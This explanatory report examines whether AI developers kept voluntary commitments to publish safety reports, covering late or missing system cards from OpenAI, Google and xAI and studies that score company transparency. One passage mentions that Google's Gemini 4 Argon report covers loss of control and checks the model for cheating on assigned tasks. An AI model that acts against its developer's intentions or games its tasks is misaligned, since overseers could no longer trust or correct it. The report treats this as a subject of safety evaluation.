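# AI safety lapses that recurred or went unremedied despite public criticism

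## What did AI developers promise, and when does a lapse count as repeated or unremedied?

In AI safety commitments, companies that build large, general-purpose AI models publicly promise to test them for dangers, report the results, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. The best-known commitments date from 2023 and 2024 and are voluntary; laws such as California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, came later. Developers have kept some of their promises and broken others. In several cases, a developer broke a promise, drew public criticism, and then did the same thing again. Whether a case counts as a repeated lapse depends on exactly what the company promised, and the wording is often looser than press coverage suggests.

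### The documents and tests at issue

A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on one model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its cards cover benchmark performance, known limitations, training information, and the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming. In red-teaming, testers attack a model, for instance by trying to get its help with a weapon. The card is most outsiders' main way to learn what a company tested before putting a model on sale.

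A developer writes a safety framework in advance to cover all its advanced models. The framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. The nonprofit evaluator METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine contained thresholds of this kind, and nine contained conditions under which the company would stop a release.

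Pre-deployment access means that an outside body, such as a government institute, tests a model before the public can use it. Government testers include the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) and its American counterpart, now called CAISI. The testers receive a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. Training may continue afterwards, and the released version can be more capable than the one they tested or have different safeguards. Ee and O'Brien pointed out this gap in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, soon after the first White House promises. Those promises did not specify whether outside experts would get the version about to be released or an earlier one that might still change.

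### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments they had negotiated with the Biden administration. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Most later complaints about missing system cards stem from this commitment.

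Almost every term in that clause leaves room for argument. The text doesn't define "significant" or "public release", so a developer can claim that a modest upgrade, or an experimental preview open to anyone with an account, isn't covered. A separate sentence sets the scope, limiting the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. A company could therefore release its best model yet and not have to publish a report, if a rival's model was slightly better.

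"Current" is ambiguous too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the frontier to be the models already on the market in July 2023. If so, the promise covers more models every year, as ordinary products overtake GPT-4. Nolan and Kahn, in the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), took the frontier to be the state of the art at the time of each release, which would limit the promise to models that beat every competitor on the day they come out.

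When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the administration changed which models the commitments covered. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies the promise to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This covers a company's new flagship even if competitors have more powerful models. It is unclear whether the seven original companies adopted the new wording; OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, published on its own site, has the July version.

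The commitments' loose wording makes them hard to apply consistently. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two researchers answered them independently for 16 companies. The two agreed on 363 of 480 answers. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

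The text also sets no deadline, so a company that published its report six months after a release could claim to have kept its word. The more natural reading is that the report should come out with the model. Under the preamble, companies have a duty to establish safety before a product reaches the public, and that duty includes publishing the results. The reports must also cover tests of the model's "fitness for deployment", which a company ought to have finished by the time it deploys. This is still an inference, and if a developer has promised nothing more specific, a late report is weaker grounds for accusing it of breaking its word than a missing one. Ee and O'Brien also noticed that the text doesn't link test results to the decision to release. A developer could publish an alarming report, release the model anyway and break no promise about reporting.

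The commitments carry no penalties, and the White House set up no monitoring. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered "substantially the same issues", which leaves open whether one state's law is enough. Wang and colleagues note that the government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the promises his administration had negotiated with the companies. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that when the commitments disappeared from Anthropic's website in early 2025, co-founder Jack Clark called the removal unintentional and said the company continued to follow them. So it is fair to hold at least Anthropic to them after the change of government.

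### The Bletchley statement of November 2023

The UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Its outcome on testing, recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker than its reputation. The document is a chair's statement, the host's summary of what a meeting agreed. It lists ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies, and records that they "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. It says tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but only in a paragraph about the role of governments. No company undertakes to hand over a model, and the statement doesn't specify how early testers would get it or in which version. The paragraph on governments ties each one's role mainly to models "developed within their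 countries", which gives the UK a weak claim on American models, although it also preserves governments' responsibilities wherever a model is in use.

The prime minister's account was much stronger. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models "before they are released" and thanked the companies for agreeing to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had. According to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), reporters could not tell whether any of this was binding. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quoted the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who welcomed the new institute without promising it a model. In the same release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that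 voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

By the following May, the AI Security Institute itself was treating the matter as settled. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) refers to a "testing agreement at Bletchley" in which leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. A developer that later released a model without showing it to the institute fell short of an understanding that two British bodies had publicly described. Whether it also broke its own promise depends on what else it had said.

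### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit on May 21, 2024, are the most precise of the three texts. According to the full text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

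They also promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments, and reaffirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. The commitments cover more models than the July 2023 text did, because a model counts as frontier AI even if it only matches the most advanced ones. The exceptions are also broad. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if it judges that the harm of disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Its approach "may evolve in the future" if the company publicly explains the change.

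These commitments are also voluntary, but their deadline makes them easy to check. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty as having published a framework by December 2025. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had not. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

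| Companies | White House | Bletchley statement | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 |
| Mistral AI, xAI | No | Yes | May 2024 |
| Cohere, IBM | September 2023 | No | May 2024 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | February 2025 |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No |
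| G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No | No | May 2024 |
| 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax | No | No | February 2025 |

The gaps in the table affect which developers can be faulted. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, never joined the White House commitments, so under these three texts its duty to report on its models begins only in May 2024.

### Recurred, unremedied, fixed, rewritten

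A lapse is conduct that breaks a developer's public promise or legal obligation, so conduct that is only unwise or disliked by critics does not count.

A lapse has recurred when the same developer repeats the conduct after being publicly criticized for it. If a developer fails to publish two reports before anyone complains, the second failure is not a recurrence. When several companies made a promise together, a repetition by any of them counts against the group. A lapse is unremedied when the developer never delivered what it promised, whether or not it had another occasion to do so. This label suits one-off promises, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power for alignment research, for which there may never be a second occasion. A lapse is fixed when the developer changed its conduct after criticism and kept to the change at the next comparable occasion that anyone can check.

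The remaining outcome is a rewritten promise, where the developer changes or withdraws the commitment and the criticized conduct no longer violates it. The Seoul text allows such changes if the company gives its reasons, and frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. Many such revisions have nothing to do with a lapse. But a developer that relaxes a rule it was breaking has not fixed anything, and counting rewritten promises as fixes would make the record look better than it is.

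Corvane, an invented developer, has promised to publish a system card on the day of every major release. It launches its flagship model, Corvane 1, on March 3 without one. Researchers and journalists complain, and the company publishes the card on March 24, three weeks late. The delay is a lapse, but it does not yet count as unremedied or repeated, because Corvane did publish the card and has not had a second launch.

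In September the company launches Corvane 2, its new flagship. If no card comes out that day, the lapse has recurred, even if the card follows after one week instead of three. The shorter delay is an improvement worth recording, but the company promised the card for release day. If a full card comes out with the model, the lapse is fixed, though a late card for Corvane 3 would count as a recurrence. An on-time card for a small, cheap variant in June would not show whether the lapse had been fixed. Calling Corvane 2 a "preview" does not exempt it from the promise if anyone can sign up and use it.

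Suppose the company had edited its policy in August to promise a card "within a reasonable time", and the card for Corvane 2 was again three weeks late by the old policy. The company would have kept its promise only by rewriting it, and the public would have waited just as long as before.

Whether a lapse is unremedied depends on whether the developer fixed it for the first model. If the card of March 24 left out the cyberattack tests that Corvane had promised to report, and the company never supplied them, the omission remains unremedied no matter how good the card for Corvane 2 is. A developer can therefore fix one lapse from a launch and leave another from the same launch unremedied.

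### Limits of the public record

The count includes only lapses that became public, and some kinds surface far more easily than others. Anyone can see that a system card is missing, but outsiders learn that a company refused a government tester early access only if the company, the tester or a leak reveals it. Wang and colleagues point out that companies never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping the White House commitments, apart from the one on public reporting, so silence is weak evidence that a company broke one. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also complained that people paid almost no attention to whether companies followed their own frameworks. The method is somewhat unfair to developers that make precise promises, since vague promises are harder to break.

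A developer that publishes its report late may still have tested the model. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". That may well have been true, but until the report came out, people deciding whether to rely on the model had only the company's word that it had been tested.

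## How often have models come out before their safety reports?

Google published its "forthcoming" report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. xAI took almost twice as long to publish one for Grok 4, and two of the models in the table below never got a model card. The table lists launches that drew complaints and, for comparison, several from the same period where the card came out with the model, so it can't show what share of all models came out before their reports. Five of the six late or missing cards are for models released between February and July 2025.

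| Developer and model | Release | First system card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | None | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | April 5, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | – |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 |
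| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | September 19, 2025 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | 0 |
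| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (limited group) | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 (probable) | 13 |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (everyone) | October 13, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | 0 |

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists only the latest date on which Google published or updated each card, so it doesn't always show when a card first appeared. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, ten weeks after its card first came out. But if the listed date is also the model's launch date, the card must have existed by launch day. This is true of Gemini 3 Pro and of Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose release date in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* matches the date listed for its card. It is harder to tell whether Argon's card was out by launch.

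### Three launches in early 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and compiles long reports, to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan on February 2, 2025. It published the system card on February 25, when it opened the tool to cheaper plans. Anyone could buy the $200 plan, so the earlier launch was a public release in the ordinary sense.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and advertised that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn reported on April 9 that the company had first called the model's safety report "forthcoming" on April 2 and had still not published it. Their article also covered a late report from OpenAI. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told them these failures were particularly disappointing because the companies had volunteered to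 produce the reports. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would bring a car or a plane to market first and look into its safety later.

Five days after that article, on April 14, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models aimed at programmers, and said it would not publish a separate system card for them.

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro followed on April 16. The next day, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that the card was six pages long and that Bankston called it "meager". A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would come once the final version of the model was available to everyone. The first version of the card didn't mention testing by outsiders. Google added a reference to external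 testers on April 28, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.

The complaint continued after the model card was published. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that members of the UK parliament raised the delay in August, and Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Part of the dispute was over whether the UK government's testers had seen the model before release, which falls under a separate promise.

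Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have been the only Google model whose card came late that spring. Two cheaper models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, had been on sale since February, and Google's list dates their cards April 15 and April 10, respectively. Those may be revision dates. If they are first publication dates, Google published both overdue cards in the week after the Fortune article.

### "Experimental" and "preview" releases

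According to PauseAI's timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on April 3 that the company had not published a model card because it considered Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release. This argument has some merit, since experimental versions change quickly and a report on a version that will be gone in six weeks is soon of limited use.

That explanation fits the promises badly, however. The White House text covers "public releases", and within days of the launch Google had opened the model to people using its Gemini app for free. The "experimental" label described how finished Google thought the product was and didn't limit who could use it. Even if the White House promise applies only to models that beat every competitor on the day they come out, Google claimed that this one did. Nolan and Kahn judged that the model was almost certainly in scope.

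A third text, the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries issued after their Hiroshima process in October 2023, is even harder to reconcile with the defense. Companies that follow it commit to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The code calls for transparency reports on all new significant releases and does not limit them to finished products.

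Google's documents also weaken the distinction between an experimental release and a preview. The April card called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". By May there was a newer preview, and Google renamed the earlier model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", after its March launch date, in a footnote to the revised card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. So the April card described the model people had already been using for three weeks, and only the label changed on April 16. Google could also document a short-lived version promptly, since it had updated the card by May 9 for a model dated May 6.

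Google had a better defense than the one it chose, though it would work only once the card existed. The promises set no deadline for a report, so the card was three weeks late by common sense but not under the text of the promises.

By November Google had dropped the distinction in practice. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview too, but published the card the same day. Google still uses the distinction in a footnote to its list of cards, where its only explanation for not having a card for Gemini 2.0 Pro is that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

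### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", which is a stronger defense than Google's. In April 2025 GPT-4.1 was not the best model available, even at programming, the work OpenAI had built it for. OpenAI reported that it scored about 55% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Google had reported about 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a system card.

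The defense depends on what "current" means in the July 2023 text. OpenAI owed a report if it means the models of that month, which GPT-4.1 clearly surpassed, but not if the frontier moves with each release, because GPT-4.1 was then below it. GPT-4.1 is also exempt under the September 2023 wording, which compares a model only with the company's own, and is a borderline case under the broader Seoul definition.

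The moving frontier is probably the more natural reading, although it is hard to believe that the White House was bargaining for a promise that could lapse because a rival had a slightly better model. Still, the companies negotiated the wording, and a critic who accuses OpenAI of breaking its word over GPT-4.1 has to rely on the less natural reading.

OpenAI's earlier practice counts against it more than the text does. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5 with a system card, even though it described GPT-4.5 in the first version of that card as not a frontier model. In April it released another model without a report, on the grounds that the model was not a frontier model.

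### xAI's Grok models

xAI had promised reports only in the Seoul text, so neither defense was its to make. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and never published a card for it. On July 9 it released Grok 4, again without one.

This time, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of rival Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4, a leading model, with no documentation of its safety testing. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems with their release practices, but said they at least tested their models and documented the results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not verify this.

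xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on August 20, 42 days after the launch and the longest delay in the table. In it xAI described its "current" methods of evaluation and gave results for the versions "now available to our customers". The wording leaves a question open that a card published at launch would have closed. Tests of the product as customers had it in August show little about what xAI had measured before it decided to release the model in July. A late report can be a report on later tests.

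xAI's next card was different on exactly this point. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) carries the date of the model's release, September 19, and the company wrote there that it had evaluated specific safety-relevant behaviors, including the potential for abuse, "prior to release". Grok 4 Fast was only a cheaper and quicker version of Grok 4, however. Grok 4.1, a full successor released on November 17, is the better test, and its card came out the same day.

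### Did Gemini 3.5 have a safety report?

In July 2026 observers complained that Gemini 3.5 had come out with no full safety report. A report did exist, but they were largely right that its contents fell short.

Part of the confusion comes from the name. On May 19, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, the fast and cheap member of the family, but not the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google can't have owed a report on Pro before releasing it. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported that Pro was still unreleased in July, when Google released another batch of small models. In September, Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described the company's flagship as repeatedly delayed.

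Google DeepMind published the model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) on the day the model launched. The PDF is seven pages long, and much of it refers readers to other cards. They have to go to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, architecture, known limitations, acceptable uses and safety policies, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for the risks and mitigations. Google did report new results on ordinary content safety. It ran automated tests comparing how often the new model and Gemini 3 Flash broke content policies or refused harmless requests, and it had specialist teams outside the development group attack the new model by hand.

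Google didn't run its full set of tests for severe dangers on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These tests check whether a model has reached the danger thresholds in Google's safety framework, which it calls "critical capability levels". Google relied instead on its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a February model that had reached none of the levels. Its stated reasons were that Gemini 3.1 Pro was its "most generally capable model" and that its assessments had found no material increase in Gemini 3.5 Flash's relevant abilities. Google did run additional cybersecurity tests, because earlier models in the series had reached an alert threshold in that area. It found that Gemini 3.5 Flash remained below the critical level, but didn't include the scores.

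Borrowing an assessment in this way is reasonable when the new model is weaker than the one originally assessed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* made that argument in December 2025, reasoning that the Flash model was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro and so unlikely to be more dangerous. The argument is much weaker for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten of the 13 benchmarks where Google's own table gives scores for both. It scored 76.2% against 70.3% on a test of programming tasks at a computer terminal, and 57.9% against 43.0% on one of financial analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on two tests of reasoning and one of handling long documents. Google could still be right that none of this raised the danger, since a model can improve at financial analysis without learning anything about pathogens. But the smaller model was better at sustained work with software tools, which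 is relevant to how far a model could automate AI research, another of the dangers in Google's framework. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card has no separate results for that danger.

None of this clearly breaks a promise. The White House text commits companies to publish the safety evaluations they have conducted, so a company that runs fewer tests has less to publish. Google also seems to have changed course within three months by evaluating a Flash model in its own right. Google DeepMind (2026) listed both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newly released Gemini 3.7 Flash as models it had evaluated for severe dangers in its August 26 card for the Gemini 3.5 audio models.

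The pace of releases helps explain the shortcuts. Shao counted four Flash models released in the 106 days up to September 2, the last one three weeks after the one before it. Google lists a card for each of the four, and the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash has the same date as the model's release. A company can keep to that schedule if most of each card refers readers to an earlier card.

### Gemini 4 Argon's first two weeks

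Google announced its next flagship model on September 30, 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as "rolling out soon". AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) that Google was releasing its most powerful model only to a limited group for the time being. In another post on October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

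No public model card seems to have accompanied the September release. The main safety document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is dated October 2026, and Google's list dates the model card October 13. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an account by Google's heads of safety and security, came out the same day. Google overwrites the dates on its list, so there could have been an earlier card. But all the other evidence suggests that Google prepared these documents for the wide release, and the most likely gap between the first users' access and the first public report is 13 days. The limited group that had access in September may have received safety information privately.

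Giving Argon to chosen partners before publishing its card was not a lapse under the White House wording, which covers only public releases. Deep Research also got its card when its audience widened, but anyone with $200 could use it on the first day. The Seoul text is not limited to public releases, but it sets no deadline. Under California's SB 53, the test is whether a developer has deployed a model to third parties, not whether the public can use it.

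The practice has a decent case behind it. Letting a few defenders of computer networks use a powerful model before attackers can get it may well reduce harm, and the people most exposed to the model in those two weeks had agreed to that exposure. The objection is that a developer restricts a model because it thinks the model is dangerous, and outsiders most need test results for models like that. For 13 days the public knew that Google had safety concerns about Argon but had no report to judge their seriousness by.

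Google did the same thing again within the month. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, the company announced a still stronger model on October 28 and gave it first to a subset of cyber defenders through Fairwind, its program for trusted users. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* on November 10, again 13 days later. A version of Google's list of cards whose newest entry is from November 5 has none for Carbon. It can't show whether Carbon's general release, or the release of Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, came with a card.

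### Late reports and thin reports

Google's eventual report on Argon runs past 90 pages, compared with six for the document of April 2025. It has separate chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on the manipulation of people, each with a section on testing by independent outsiders. About 30 pages, starting on page 63, cover loss of control, meaning the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. They include an examination of how much the model speeds up AI research and a check for cheating on assigned tasks. Google had been moving toward fuller reporting for a year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) noted that it held more essential information than earlier cards, and Google added a separate document on the most severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

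Late safety reports and thin ones are separate problems, and a developer can fix one without fixing the other. Meta published a card for Llama 4 on the day of release, but Nolan and Kahn reported that critics found it too short and lacking in detail. Critics of thin reports often cite page counts. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable has 319 pages, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 has 77, and Google's report on Gemini 3 has 26.

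Those numbers are a poor guide to what a company tested. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the cards of the time test by test. For cyberattacks, it cited seven pages of Anthropic's card and three of Google's, but still credited Google's with a "high level of detail". Google had given numerical results, compared them with those of other AI models, stated where the model stood against its thresholds, and published the tests so that others could run them. Scores and public tests are more useful to an outside researcher than a much longer description. Meta's card had "minimal details" and no numerical results on cyberattacks.

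Page counts also depend on how a company organizes its documents. One developer puts everything in a single card, while Google has spread the same kind of material over a model card, a framework report and the cards of earlier models. The seven pages on Gemini 3.5 Flash look very short beside 319, but they refer readers to many more pages, most of which concern other models.

Some omissions save almost no space. Naming the outside organizations that tested Gemini 3 would have taken one line, but a critic writing on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, complained that Google did not name them. The critic pointed out that with the names, readers could have asked the testers to confirm Google's basic account.

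### Recurred, stopped or changed form

Fortune published Bankston's criticism of the Deep Research delay on April 9, 2025, and five days later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no card. This repeated the lapse only if OpenAI's promise covered GPT-4.1, which is the less natural reading. On that reading, the missing card remains unremedied. Otherwise, the Deep Research card was the only late one. OpenAI published the cards for o3 and GPT-5, which it regarded as frontier models, when it released them, so the lapse counts as fixed for those models. Critics have since turned to the contents of OpenAI's cards, particularly the missing risk tiers in those from 2026.

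Google published the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the next comparable flagship after Gemini 2.5 Pro, on time even though it called the model a preview. That meets the definition of a fix. A new form of delay appeared in the fall of 2026, but it comes before the public release instead of after it and breaks none of the voluntary promises as written. It would become a lapse if Google expanded the limited group until "limited" meant as little as "experimental" did in 2025.

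xAI's record has both outcomes. It never made good the missing card for Grok 3. The Grok 4 delay was a second failure of the same kind, but most of the criticism came after it, so it isn't a clear recurrence. The lateness stopped with Grok 4 Fast, and Grok 4.1 confirmed the change. Two launches in the fall of 2025 are too few to vouch for the models xAI has released in 2026.

Meta and Anthropic published their safety reports on the day of release in the launches compared here. Meta's card contained very little, which made it easier to finish on time.

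## What do studies that score many companies show?

Launches that drew complaints are a biased sample, because journalists rarely write about system cards published on time. Several research groups have instead scored many developers by the same criteria. They broadly agree that a few large American companies publish much more about safety than everyone else, and that most developers publish very little. Their studies are less useful for judging which companies keep their promises, because only one focuses on promises the companies had made.

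### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, using documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3%.

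The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership directly explains only a little of this gap of almost 34 percentage points. It could earn a company points on two questions about sharing information, but these were worth two points out of 30, or less than seven percentage points.

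The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper's summary gives an average score of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, but its detailed results give 22.9%. The averages differ because the summary counts Palantir as a zero, while the detailed results give it full marks. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir doesn't develop frontier models, so the commitment didn't apply to it. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company protects its weights badly, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret.

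Default points raise the overall scores too. Companies that make no audio or image models received all four points for watermarking, which is how Anthropic got four of its 24 points. Palantir got half of its 14 points from defaults.

### From a system card to a point

One of the 30 questions, "Report safety evaluations", concerns the promise at issue in most complaints about missing system cards. To give a company the point, Wang and colleagues required that it had publicly reported safety evaluations of its models, and that these addressed severe risks, such as biological weapons or harm to children, and not only toxic language and bias. For OpenAI, they looked at o1, its flagship at the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately searched OpenAI's own documents, each recording a source and a supporting quotation, and the whole team discussed any disagreement. The o1 system card includes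 safety evaluations, so OpenAI got the point. That point was worth 3.3 percentage points of OpenAI's overall score and a seventh of its score for public reporting.

Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got this point, although it required little. Amazon got it by reporting that it had evaluated its Nova models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Because the question is yes-or-no, a brief statement can score as much as a hundred-page model card. Amazon got no points on the separate question about adversarial testing because it had described its methods without giving the results.

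Neither the commitment nor the test sets a deadline, so a card as late as the one for Deep Research would earn the same point as one published on the day of the model's release. The researchers scored only each company's flagship model, so a company would get the point even if it had released another model without a card.

### Why OpenAI leads the ranking and still draws the most complaints

OpenAI ranks first even though it is probably the developer that critics most often accuse of breaking its word. The ranking and the accusations are largely about different conduct.

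OpenAI earned its lead mostly on commitments unrelated to late reports. It got full marks for red-teaming, information sharing, watermarking and rewards for people who find flaws. On public reporting, the commitment that matters most for system cards, it got five points out of seven, behind Anthropic with seven and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia with six each. OpenAI lost one point for not describing o1's limitations comprehensively and another for not stating appropriate uses.

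The rules of evidence also favored companies that publish a lot. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately disclosed, and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because it let companies control their own scores. But companies rarely announce that they have broken a promise, so evidence that one has usually comes from the kinds of sources the study excluded.

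They also gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study does not cover some of the best-known complaints. Its evidence ends before the launches of Deep Research and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power was not one of the White House commitments.

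OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is fragile because it was one point, and the two scorers had initially disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers.

### Did companies become less open in 2025?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, ranging from training data and water use to safety tests and rules for users. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

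The two averages aren't directly comparable because only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and produced the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. They also made several stricter. For example, a company could get a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for.

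The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports for the index, and many disclosed new information in them. Only seven companies wrote their own in 2025. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources, including those for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the largest drop, and the change of method may explain some of that.

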